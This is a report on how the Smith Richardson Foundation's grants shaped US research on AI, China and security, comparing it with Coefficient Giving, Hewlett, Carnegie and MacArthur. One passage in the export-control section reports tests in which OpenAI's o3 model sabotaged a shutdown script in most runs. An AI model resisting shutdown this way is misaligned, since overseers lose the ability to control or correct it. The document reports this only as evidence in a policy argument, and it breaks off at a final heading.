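# The Smith Richardson Foundation's influence on US thinking about AI and security, compared with other AI policy funders

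## What the Smith Richardson Foundation is and how its giving can be traced

The Smith Richardson Foundation is a private US foundation that pays scholars and think tanks to study public policy. It runs its grant programmes from Westport, Connecticut, and its finances from Greensboro, North Carolina. One of its two main programmes, on national security and foreign policy, has paid for work on artificial intelligence, including studies of China's strength in the field.

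Because the foundation has a conservative reputation, people tend to assume that it sees AI mainly as a contest with China and that its money has influenced American policy. Testing either assumption requires knowing what the foundation paid for, and the public record shows only part of that.

### From cold remedies to public policy

H. Smith Richardson and his wife, Grace Jones Richardson, set up the Smith Richardson Foundation in 1935. Their money came from the Vick Chemical Company, the maker of Vicks VapoRub. Richardson's father had founded the company in North Carolina, and Richardson built it into one of the world's leading makers of over-the-counter medicines. Procter & Gamble bought it in 1985. According to the foundation's *Our Mission and History*, Richardson believed strongly in private property and free enterprise, and also believed that the richer a citizen was, the more time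 and thought he owed to problems of government.

The foundation began its current focus on public policy under R. Randolph Richardson, who became president in 1973. Leslie Lenkowsky, its research director from 1976 to 1983, described those years in *Flouting Conventional Wisdom* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015). Richardson's rule was to "find good people who are going our way and support them", and he looked for scholars too little known, or too far from the mainstream, to attract other donors. Lenkowsky credits the grants with a key role in advancing supply-side economics (the case for growth through lower taxes and lighter regulation) and an anti-Communist foreign policy, on a budget of a few million dollars a year. His account may be too favorable, since he was a former employee writing a tribute within days of Richardson's death.

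Peter L. Richardson, a nephew, took over as president in 1992. The tax returns collected on ProPublica's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc* list him as chairman and president up to 2023. The 2024 return lists him only as chairman, with Marin Strmecki as president and director of programmes. Strmecki has directed the programmes, and so overseen the grant-making, since at least 2010.

Critics call the foundation conservative or neoconservative, with reason. Militarist Monitor's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a hostile profile, points to its long support for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, and for institutions around early neoconservatives such as Irving Kristol and Norman Podhoretz. But the same profile reports that most of the nearly $170 million the foundation gave between 1996 and 2005 went to education and scholarship. Yale and Harvard each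 received more than $7 million; AEI came fourth with just under $6 million, about 3.5% of the total. The foundation has also funded centrist policy research organisations such as the Brookings Institution and RAND. The label "conservative" fits the foundation's history and many of its grantees, but it is a poor guide to the purpose of any single grant.

### The security programme and how it picks projects

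The foundation's International Security and Foreign Policy Program aims to help the "U.S. policy community" develop sound strategies for national security and foreign affairs, according to the current program text as reproduced by Granted AI, a grant-search service. The foundation describes great-power competition as a traditional challenge and the challenges "posed by disruptive technologies" as new. It also invites work on the "emerging alignment of adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and on how the United States should reshape its political, military and economic power in response.

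AI does not appear there by name, and neither does deterrence. Readers have to infer the foundation's view of AI from "disruptive technologies", which the text lists as a separate kind of challenge from great-power competition. The idea predates the current interest in AI. In his letter in the foundation's *Annual Report 2009*, Peter Richardson observed that new technologies had opened new areas of competition among states and strengthened non-state actors.

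An applicant begins with a concept paper. The guidelines that Granted AI copies allow six pages (the template still gives five) for the issue and its relevance to policy, the people, the work plan, the products, a timeline and a budget. If the staff like it, they ask for a full proposal. Mark Steinmeyer, who runs the foundation's domestic programme, explained the later steps in a questionnaire for the American Economic Association:

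1. Three outside experts review the proposal, typically a mix of subject knowledge, method and policy experience.
2. The program officer and the director of programmes decide whether to put it on the slate for one of the board's three yearly meetings.
3. The board reads the proposal, the reviews and the applicant's reply, and makes the final decision.

Requests for $50,000 or less do not have to wait for a board meeting. Steinmeyer described only the domestic programme. The written guidelines set out the same process for both programmes, so the security programme probably works in much the same way, but its use of three reviewers is an inference.

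Steinmeyer also volunteered that most successful proposals come about through networking, that the foundation issues no formal calls for proposals, and that it often turns down well-designed studies because they have little bearing on policy. Sometimes the board declines a project but asks the staff to rework it with the applicant. The changes can include new research questions, so the foundation helps shape some proposals as well as choosing among them.

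The foundation supports younger scholars through a separate competition, the Strategy and Policy Fellows programme, which each year awards at least three grants of $60,000. Each grant supports one person to research and write a book on foreign policy, security, or military or diplomatic history. The notice in University at Albany's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, for the round that closed in June 2026, lists the intended applicants as junior or adjunct faculty, research associates and postdoctoral researchers, with priority for those who earned a doctorate in the past seven years. Edited volumes and co-authored books do not qualify. Another competition, the World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship, has supported doctoral students since 2008.

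### The money, and which year it belongs to

The most reliable figures come from Form 990-PF, the yearly public tax return on which a US private foundation lists its grants and assets. At the end of 2024 the foundation had total assets of $557.9 million. Siviq, a site that reproduces the return line by line, shows $22,921,010 in grants paid that year. Grantable's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc* lists 282 grants, which works out to an average of about $81,000 each. Some of the money went to things other than policy research, including $50,000 to a school in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and $5,000 to a charity in Maryland.

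Several companies repackage these returns for fundraisers, but their year labels differ. Kindora gives "2025" as the fiscal year for assets of $557.9 million, revenue of $39.8 million and expenses of $34.5 million, all matching the 2024 return. GrantExec's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc* shows $517.8 million for "2023", which is the 2022 figure. These sites probably label returns by the year the tax authority received them, which Cause IQ lists as November 2023 for the 2022 return and November 2024 for the 2023 return. Because of this lag, a grant can take almost two years to appear in a return. Impala's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc* also attributes the 2024 total to 512 grantees, which cannot be right if there were 282 grants.

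There is a larger discrepancy in the foundation's total assets for 2020. One figure in circulation, credited to that year's annual report, is $839 million, while the tax return lists $546.9 million. They can both be correct. The foundation shares an investment pool, Moorings Capital LLC, with three other tax-exempt entities, and in 2024 it owned about 65.59% of the pool. Its annual reports use consolidated accounts, which count the whole pool and then subtract the other owners' part further down. In 2009, for example, reported assets of $632.3 million included $184.7 million that belonged to the others. The 2020 tax return figure is 65% of $839 million, very close to the foundation's 2024 share of the pool, so consolidation is probably the explanation and $546.9 million the better measure of the foundation's own wealth.

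The largest payments to security-minded think tanks in 2024, with the years corrected, are listed below. The sums combine entries in Kindora and Grantable, and they are minimums because Kindora's list of the largest grants stops at $175,000.

| Grantee | Payments in the 2024 return | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | seven, from $175,000 to $300,000 | $1,639,283 |
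| Institute for the Study of War | three, from $196,710 to $321,750 | $818,460 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | three, from $200,000 to $250,000 | $655,652 |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies | $400,000 and $250,000 | $650,000 |
| American Enterprise Institute | five, from $20,000 to $270,000 | $628,000 |
| American Foreign Policy Council | $400,000 and $145,530 | $545,530 |

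Calling these "security grantees" is a judgement, because the return does not sort grants by programme and AEI also works on domestic policy. The table leaves out universities for the same reason, though Stanford received at least $674,316.

The mix of recipients has changed over ten years. Powerbase's *Smith Richardson Foundation* records 2015 funding of $997,764 for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, $500,315 for CNAS and $190,000 for RAND. Neither Hudson nor RAND appears among the largest payments of 2024. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish group, received $7,500 in both 2014 and 2015, but by 2022 it had a single grant of $400,000.

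### Why nobody can add up the AI grants

The return has a field for each grant's purpose. In the entries that Kindora and Grantable reproduce, that field always reads "general operating support", which normally means funding for an organisation as a whole rather than a named project. A search of the return for AI would therefore miss an AI study at CSIS or CNAS, even a large one.

The "general operating support" label is also unreliable. US tax rules require a foundation to report in more detail on grants to certain recipients that are not ordinary public charities, and for those few the 2024 return includes a fuller statement of purpose. One of them, the Outcomes Research Institute, appears in the main list with $200,000 for general operating support, but in the fuller statement the foundation describes the grant as support for a specific project, an "International Comparative Education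 Policy Lab". Applicants must also submit a work plan and a budget, and the foundation's seven separate payments to CSIS, one of them for $249,804, look like seven project budgets. Kindora is therefore probably wrong to conclude from the label that the foundation backs institutions "rather than one-off projects".

The Smith Richardson Foundation's annual reports are far more useful than its tax returns. The 2009 report gives a title, lead researcher, amount and short summary for nearly every policy grant. One entry lists a $234,845 grant to the Cyber Conflict Studies Association for James Mulvenon to apply ideas such as deterrence and escalation to conflict in cyberspace. A tax return worded like the 2024 one would have given only the recipient's name and the amount.

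Annual reports also have gaps. Their summaries describe what a researcher planned to do, which may differ from the work produced. The 2009 report leaves $679,400 of grants unlisted and has no information on rejected proposals. The foundation can award a grant in one year and pay it in another, so adding a figure from an annual report to one from a tax return can count the same grant twice. In 2009 it awarded $15.8 million and paid out $20.9 million. Even with a complete list, researchers would have to decide which grants count as AI. In 2009 the domestic programme gave the University of Pennsylvania $242,775 to test a statistical model that predicted which people on parole or probation would commit new crimes, which some readers would now call an AI grant.

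Grantees' acknowledgements add some detail. A book or report that thanks the foundation links its money to a specific piece of work, which the tax return cannot do. Many acknowledgements are less specific. America Abroad Media's *Smith Richardson Foundation* carries the foundation's logo and mission statement but gives no amount, year or project, while the 2009 report lists $300,000 for a series of television programmes for Muslim audiences and $175,000 for a journalism fellowship. A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that the foundation gave nothing. Lenkowsky recalls that in Randolph Richardson's day, grant agreements barred recipients from acknowledging the foundation in public unless their own institution's rules required it. Some grantees now name it openly, which suggests that the foundation has dropped the clause, though no public document confirms this.

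Some of the foundation's AI projects can be identified from the record, but there may be others, so the record is not enough to calculate a total or AI's share of the foundation's giving.

### Competition, risk and the meanings of influence

Two frames recur in arguments over AI funding. In the competition frame, AI is chiefly a source of national power, and the United States must stay ahead of China. In the risk frame, AI is chiefly a technology that could cause catastrophic harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, whoever builds it. A single study can contain both, so it is useful to ask which one determines its research question and recommendations.

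Deterrence is narrower than competition. It means preventing an adversary's action by making the expected penalty greater than the expected gain. If an attack would bring a gain G with probability p and a penalty C with probability q, deterrence works when the adversary believes that qC is greater than pG. A government can threaten a heavier or more certain penalty, or harden the target so that an attack is less likely to succeed. A country can race ahead in AI without deterring anyone. It could also use deterrence to stop a rival's reckless AI project, which is a risk-frame goal.

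"Influence" can refer to three claims, each of which needs different evidence. One is that a funder affects which questions people study. The programme text and Steinmeyer's account of the selection process support a weak version of this claim, because they document that the foundation publishes priorities, rejects work without policy relevance and sometimes asks for new research questions. The strong version, that a study would not have existed without the grant, is much harder to show.

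Another claim is that funders help decide who will be in a field ten or twenty years later by supporting researchers now. The $60,000 book grants are openly meant to do this. Lenkowsky cites Martin Feldstein and Michael Boskin, economists whom the foundation backed early and who later chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The support is documented, but it is doubtful that their rise depended on it, since both might well have succeeded anyway.

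It is hardest to prove that a funder changed a decision. The foundation's best-known possible example is supply-side economics. According to Militarist Monitor, Irving Kristol helped persuade the foundation to back research by the writer Jude Wanniski, and also convinced the congressman Jack Kemp, who took the theory to Ronald Reagan. Even in this case, where the people and the policy are known, the result also depended on Kemp's and Reagan's own choices. Proving that an AI study changed a decision would require identifying an official who used the finding and would otherwise have decided differently.

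## The case for treating AI as competition with China, and the studies the foundation paid for

The case for treating AI as competition with China starts from the claim that a country with better AI will have a richer economy and a stronger military. Proponents usually add that China is closing the gap with the United States and would take the lead if the United States alone slowed down. The Smith Richardson Foundation has paid for several studies of how fast China is catching up. Their authors agree that China is a serious rival but doubt that the United States can do much to hold it back.

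### The argument for staying ahead

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank, makes the economic case most clearly in *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024), which the Smith Richardson Foundation supported.

Its reasoning starts from the large fixed costs of research, design and machinery that a maker of advanced goods must pay before it sells anything. In ITIF's hypothetical example, a firm has fixed costs of $400,000 and spends another $10,000 to make each unit. ITIF gives the price as $14,450 per unit, but its results are correct only at $14,500. At that price, the firm breaks even at about 89 units, makes $50,000 if it sells 100, and loses $62,500 if it sells 75. If it also has to put 20% of its revenue into new research, it must sell 250 units to break even.

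So a subsidised rival can push the firm from profit into loss by taking a quarter of its sales. The firm then cuts research, its next product is worse, and it loses more sales. ITIF sees this pattern in the fall of Lucent and Nortel, two North American makers of telecoms equipment, and of the American solar panel industry. Leading AI models probably have a similar cost structure, since training one is very expensive and each additional use is cheap by comparison.

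ITIF is less convincing when it treats the world market as fixed in size. Ten advanced industries made up 11.9% of world output in 1995 and 11.8% in 2020, and ITIF concludes that China's gains must come at other countries' expense. That is true of market shares, but the world economy grew a great deal in those 25 years, so American firms could lose share and still sell more.

ITIF also expects that if China could innovate as well as the West, it would be harder to punish with sanctions and would build better weapons from civilian technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the security argument much further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They wrote the paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. The institute has received Smith Richardson grants, but it credits the Sarah Scaife Foundation with supporting the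 series in which this paper appeared.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that when arms control works, it does so by counting and capping weapons. AI offers nothing comparable to count. It depends on computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing email, and an inspector would see no change in it.

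They also think that the two sides would not comply equally, because American courts would enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record in the Cold War. And because China is behind in both models and chips, it would gain from any agreement that slowed the United States. They conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent. With strict enforcement, they think, Western control of these inputs could last towards the longer end of the estimated five to ten years.

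The point about unequal compliance is the strongest, because it would hold even if inspectors knew exactly what to look for. The point about counting is weaker, because Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking advanced chips. They admit that chips get past the current controls. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought the same chips through cloud services. If governments could track chips well enough to make export controls work, they might also be able to count them under a treaty. But a treaty, unlike export controls, would need inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

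In the paper, Dodge and Hochberg also raise a worry from the risk frame. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 with one. They take this as a sign that controlling the spread of the most advanced AI is "incredibly important", but their remedy is still to outpace China and deny it advanced AI. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of the section containing this passage and that they edited it.

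### What the funded studies found

The foundation has supported work on Chinese AI since at least 2019. That year, Crumpler's *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, a report for the think tank CSIS, measured China's progress against its four strategic goals for AI. Crumpler found the progress uneven but thought China's commitment to building its own capacity could make it a world-leading AI power in the coming decades. He also argued that Chinese advances could complement and speed up American ones. He warned Washington against "counterproductive policies" that would damage American innovation for little or no gain, and recommended a positive agenda for developing AI at home.

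Six organisations gave general support to the series that included Crumpler's report: the Smith Richardson Foundation, Microsoft, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the General Electric Foundation and Japan's trade promotion agency. CSIS does not say what share each contributed. Several of these backers had a commercial interest in open trade with China, so it would be a mistake to read the report's advice as the Smith Richardson Foundation's own view, and it may simply be Crumpler's.

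ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) has a clearer tie to the foundation. ITIF says the foundation supported its project on how innovative Chinese industries are, which included the AI study, but doesn't give the amount. The author, Hodan Omaar, drew on case studies of two start-ups, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI; interviews and a roundtable with experts, most of whom were allowed to speak anonymously; and data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. The data show China ahead on volume but behind on most measures of quality.

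| Measure in ITIF's 2024 study | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,944 | 9,500 |
| Estimated investment in them, 2014–2024 | $86 billion | $605 billion |
| Notable machine-learning models, 2023 | 15 | 61 |
| Publications on generative AI, as of 2023 | about 12,450 | 12,030 |
| Places among the ten most-cited institutions in generative AI | 1 | 5 |
| AI patents also filed in another jurisdiction | 4% | 32% |
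| Origin of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2019 | 10% | 35% |
| Origin of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2022 | 26% | 28% |

The investment gap is probably smaller than it looks. ITIF also cites research that found Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That research used a much broader definition, covering 9,623 firms, so the two figures can't simply be added.

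To show that Chinese models were catching up, Omaar relied partly on SuperCLUE, a set of tests on which the best American model led the best Chinese one by six points in April 2024 and by four in June. This is thin evidence, because two months is a short time and SuperCLUE tests understanding of Chinese, where Chinese developers should do best. Omaar nevertheless concluded in the study that it was only a matter of time before China caught up with the United States, and perhaps overtook it. In the press release, ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), Omaar went further and credited China with models "that exceed those of its global peers", although the study found that American models still performed better overall.

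ITIF's language about China is hawkish, and in the wider study it compared the country to "a fire-breathing dragon on government-provided steroids". Its policy advice on AI is much milder, treating AI as a competition but focusing on the United States' own performance. Four of Omaar's eight recommendations concern development: more private research, better federal funding, a national data strategy, and avoiding policies that weaken American firms and help Chinese ones. The other four concern adoption: a national roadmap, faster use of AI in government, support for digital transformation, and incentives for training workers. None of the eight calls for tighter controls on China or deals with accidents or loss of control.

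The foundation's role is largest in *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026), a CSIS report that names it as the source of "primary funding". Some parts drew on related projects that CSIS paid for from its general funds. Scott Kennedy, who runs the CSIS programme on China's economy, worked on the subject for eight years. He studied how China's technological strength turns into military power and diplomatic influence, using factory visits, anonymous interviews, Chinese documents and statistics.

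Kennedy writes about high technology in general and sorts industries by whether China has succeeded and whether its efforts have disrupted the world market. He considers electric vehicles a disruptive success, pharmaceuticals a success without disruption, commercial aircraft a failure without disruption, and advanced semiconductors a disruptive failure. He expects this mixed record to continue. He calls China a peer of the United States in AI.

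Kennedy's chapter on "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on civilian industry for military purposes, is the most relevant to security. He thinks the policy has supplemented China's military strength, whereas many American discussions treat it as a major source. Between 2010 and 2024, the funds connected with the policy came to $105.8 billion in his text and $108.5 billion in his chart, under 5% of China's official military budgets over the same years. Huawei alone spent nearly twice as much on research. He credits China's military modernisation mostly to its traditional defence companies.

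AI is one of the exceptions, and commercial firms have probably contributed a good deal to it. Kennedy draws on a Georgetown University database of almost 3,000 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and other regular military suppliers made up 11 of the 15 most successful bidders. But more than 70% of the companies that won at least two contracts were ordinary commercial AI firms, and their work included surveillance, drone control and the assessment of AI models. Contract counts are weak evidence of how well the technology works in the field. Kennedy also reports that distrust between the military and private companies still limits their cooperation.

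Kennedy recommends "calibrated coupling", which means deciding industry by industry how closely the American and Chinese economies should connect. He accepts that the United States must keep some technology from the Chinese military, and he does not challenge the government's choice of companies to blacklist. He objects to controls that keep growing. The Biden administration promised tight limits on a few technologies, but the restrictions spread from the most advanced chips to older ones and then to the whole car industry. Kennedy says the chances that such a strategy will backfire are "quite high". He would rather see the United States make large advances with a narrow lead than keep the same lead while both countries slow down.

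Kennedy, ITIF and Crumpler all treat China as the main point of comparison, which supports the assumption that the foundation's AI work is about competition. That assumption is wrong if "competition" means containment. None of this shows what the foundation's board thinks about export controls, because CSIS takes no institutional positions and a funder can choose a study's question without choosing its conclusions. The foundation's tax returns don't identify projects, so the studies that acknowledge its funding may also be an unrepresentative sample of what it paid for.

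### Export controls and where Chinese models stand now

Dodge and Hochberg disagree with Kennedy and ITIF mainly about what happens after the United States denies China an input. Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to gain years of advantage, while Kennedy and ITIF expect China to get around the controls and eventually build its own supply.

ITIF's evidence in 2024 was more mixed than its conclusion. In a study Omaar cited, developers had used Nvidia chips to build 17 of 20 Chinese language models, which shows how much China depended on American technology. Some of the experts she interviewed thought the export controls that began in October 2022 were hurting Chinese AI in the short term. Others thought the controls would not hold China back for long, because companies had stocks of chips and were buying more from resellers, renting computing power in the cloud and turning to domestic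 suppliers. ITIF agreed with the second group and concluded that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI were unlikely to succeed.

Two years later both groups look partly right. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones "by several months or more", and he put much of the lag down to computing power (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. So as of April, China had not overtaken the United States, which ITIF's press release had suggested might happen soon, and Kennedy's word "peer" overstates China's position if it refers to the best models.

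It fits better if it refers to use. Many Chinese companies publish their model weights, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Chan reported that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Dodge and Hochberg think China is following a strategy of training its models on the outputs of American ones, then giving its models away and damaging the American companies' business. Chan agrees that Chinese laboratories have copied in this way on a large scale, and wants to stop it, but he thinks their progress also comes from real innovations in efficiency, which they had to make because they were short of chips.

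The evidence on chips is harder to interpret. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips; by 2025 Chinese makers had almost 41%. This is consistent with Chan's view that the controls may end up speeding China's chip development, even though they slowed its AI in the near term. But Chinese makers could also have gained share simply because the US government banned sales of Nvidia's better chips. In 2014, long before the main controls, China had already set a goal of leading every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Nobody can observe how quickly its chipmakers would have advanced without the controls.

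In September 2026, before a visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) listed the major decisions the United States had yet to make, including whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology, and how to regulate increasingly capable Chinese open models. CNAS regularly receives grants from the foundation.

### How much of the work is about deterrence

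"Deterrence" is a poor description of these studies. A study of AI and deterrence would examine whether the technology makes an adversary more or less willing to attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) addresses this problem. Under mutual assured destruction, each side has nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, so an attacker can expect devastating retaliation. If AI helped one side find and destroy the other's weapons, retaliation would become less likely and the threat of it would deter less. Nothing links that commentary to the Smith Richardson Foundation.

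Crumpler, Omaar and Kennedy asked how innovative China is and what the United States should do about it. Kennedy discusses deterrence in only one place in his report, and only in economic terms. He lists seven benefits of staying connected to China, including the ability to impose costs if Beijing threatens economic coercion. On this view, cutting ties would weaken deterrence because the United States would have less to withhold.

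Little foundation-funded work on AI in nuclear command, autonomous weapons, wargaming or crisis escalation is easy to find. The nearest matches are doctoral dissertations that received the foundation's World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship:

- Reid Pauly's "Coercive Assurance", on coercion, which appears among the awards in the MIT Department of Political Science's *Winners Announced*.
- Nicholas Blanchette's "Fog Machines", on how states signal advanced military capabilities. The department reported it in *PhD Students Nicholas Blanchette, Wenyan Deng and Raymond Wang awarded World Politics Statecraft Fellowships* (2022).
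- Daniel Cebul's study of ambiguity, signalling and escalation in international crises, a 2026 award that the department announced in *PhD student Daniel Cebul receives World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship*.

All three are on subjects close to deterrence, but none has AI in its title. Blanchette's subject could well include it, since AI is an advanced capability that governments may want to reveal or hide. These notices cover only seven students at one university. The fellowship has made up to twenty awards a year since 2008, so it could have supported as many as 380 dissertations by 2026. One on AI and escalation could easily be among them, and the foundation's book grants for younger scholars might have produced a book on the subject too. The foundation funded similar research on another new technology in 2009, with a grant on deterrence in cyberspace.

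Other donors have paid for recent work on AI and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists produced a report on the subject with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology (FAS 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits the Hess Foundation and four individual donors with funding its report on AI and nuclear security (NTI 2025).

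## How the other funders see AI, and where their grants overlap

Other funders have a clearer public record than the Smith Richardson Foundation on several AI subjects, including nuclear risk. Among them, Coefficient Giving, the Hewlett Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation are useful comparisons. These four differ over what AI is most likely to damage, but all have supported think tanks that Smith Richardson also supports, so their different language about AI may not lead to very different research.

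### What each funder worries about

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, directs grants for wealthy donors. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving puts catastrophic risk first. In its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work writes that "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it". "Transformative" means able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many experts now expect such AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donations to AI safety, which organisations can use well only if they have already grown. The post does not mention China.

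Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The funder's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a $68 million renewal over three years. Little of Resolution's or Redwood's work depends on China having an AI industry.

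Hewlett, a large California foundation, tries to combine the risk frame with the competition frame. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an initiative on emerging technology and security, which aims to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its president, Amber Miller, described progress and safety as "natural complements". The money is meant to protect power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, reduce the security risks of new technologies, and help governments write rules for them. The work on rules also includes support for "vital American leadership".

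Two of Hewlett's exploratory grants, worth $2.5 million each, went to the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, and to Vanderbilt University. Hoover is using its grant for a Tech Futures Lab that will run wargames and foresight exercises. Its reasons for the lab include China's growing technological ability and the chance of a shock that leaves the United States at a disadvantage. Amy Zegart, who co-leads the lab, complains that discussions of technology risk are too often "driven by fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture". Vanderbilt is building a test system for AI propaganda. Its researchers will generate messages like those of a hostile influence campaign, hide them among real online conversations, and try to detect them and trace the network behind them.

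The Carnegie Corporation of New York is mainly concerned that AI could push a crisis between nuclear powers out of control. In its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), program officer James McKeon sees "new pathways to escalation" in new technology, in space and in how fast a crisis can now unfold. One of the grants gives the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, $400,000 to teach nuclear specialists about AI. According to the grant record, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence. The course will take 25 to 30 of them a year. A $450,000 grant pays Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding group, to use many AI agents to simulate how a crisis escalates and to test ways of calming it.

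The Carnegie Corporation also funds research on a less obvious danger, which it describes under the title *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)*. With a 2024 grant, SIPRI is studying how AI in conventional forces could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if the AI has no direct link to them. So deterrence is a regular theme of the AI research that the Carnegie Corporation funds, though it hardly appears in the Smith Richardson Foundation's known AI studies.

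MacArthur has moved away from this field. MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* dates the end of its nuclear programme to 2023 and the start of its AI programme to 2025. The new programme is about who benefits from AI. MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity* lists its areas of work as the economy and the workforce, with a focus on young people in Chicago; AI that communities help develop; and nonprofits' use of AI. MacArthur is still working out a strategy and is not accepting unsolicited proposals.

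It has nevertheless begun to make grants. In February 2026 it announced $10 million, including $2 million for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, to expand its work on national security and AI. MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* also lists $2 million for Brookings and $1 million for New America, a Washington think tank, to start an international dialogue on shared AI problems and do related work on geopolitics. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million to better measure AI's effects on the economy and workers.

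MacArthur made these grants in support of Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. "Security" is one of the coalition's five subjects, but it mostly means protecting the public from companies and institutions that use AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits 500 million to build a people centered future* gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples. The coalition announced its first pooled grants, worth more than $18 million, in May 2026. They include $10 million for an open call. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) lists the call's focus as education, labour and the economy, and culture, and does not include security.

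### How the budgets compare

The Smith Richardson Foundation paid $22.9 million in grants across all subjects in 2024. Granted AI puts the foundation's yearly total between $21.1 million and $26.4 million from 2020 to 2024. Hewlett's new initiative, at about $20 million a year, will nearly match Smith Richardson's entire grant spending.

| Funder | Most useful figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
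| Smith Richardson Foundation | $22.9 million paid in 2024 | All subjects |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety, security and training people for the field |
| Hewlett | $100 million through 2031 | AI, biotechnology and quantum computing |
| Carnegie Corporation | $850,000 approved in December 2025 | Two grants that clearly involve AI |
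| MacArthur | $10 million announced in February 2026 | AI and society, including security |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Ten foundations, including MacArthur |

Coefficient Giving is far larger than the others. Its AI commitments in 2025 were about 15 times the Smith Richardson Foundation's grants in 2024. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, three times what the foundation gave away from 2020 to 2024. The Resolution grant alone was larger than that five-year total. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), about a third of it to AI.

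The comparison is rough, because Coefficient Giving counts a multi-year grant in full when it commits the money, while the Smith Richardson figure is what the foundation paid out that year. Coefficient Giving's description of its AI total also doesn't mention policy research, so the total may leave out its grants to think tanks.

The Carnegie Corporation has no separate AI programme, and its AI spending is small. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) listed 57 grants worth $38.5 million from its December board meeting. The course for nuclear specialists and the crisis simulation received about 2% of the money. Both grants also appear in the $8.2 million announcement of January 2026, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Two months before the board meeting, the Corporation had announced another seven grants on how new technologies affect nuclear risk. *$3.2 Million in Grants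 to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025) lists AI among those technologies, along with outer space and others, but AI's share of the money is unclear.

MacArthur's total is also uncertain, because the Humanity AI announcement doesn't break down the $500 million by foundation. An equal split would be $10 million a year each, the same as MacArthur's February grants, but nothing suggests that the members agreed to one.

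Coefficient Giving also decides faster than the Smith Richardson Foundation, where all but the smallest proposals normally wait for a board meeting. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety.

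These differences in total funding matter less in security policy than in technical safety research, which needs expensive computing and has to compete with AI companies for staff. A think tank can produce a study for a few hundred thousand dollars, so a small foundation can still be one of its main donors.

### One think tank, several funders

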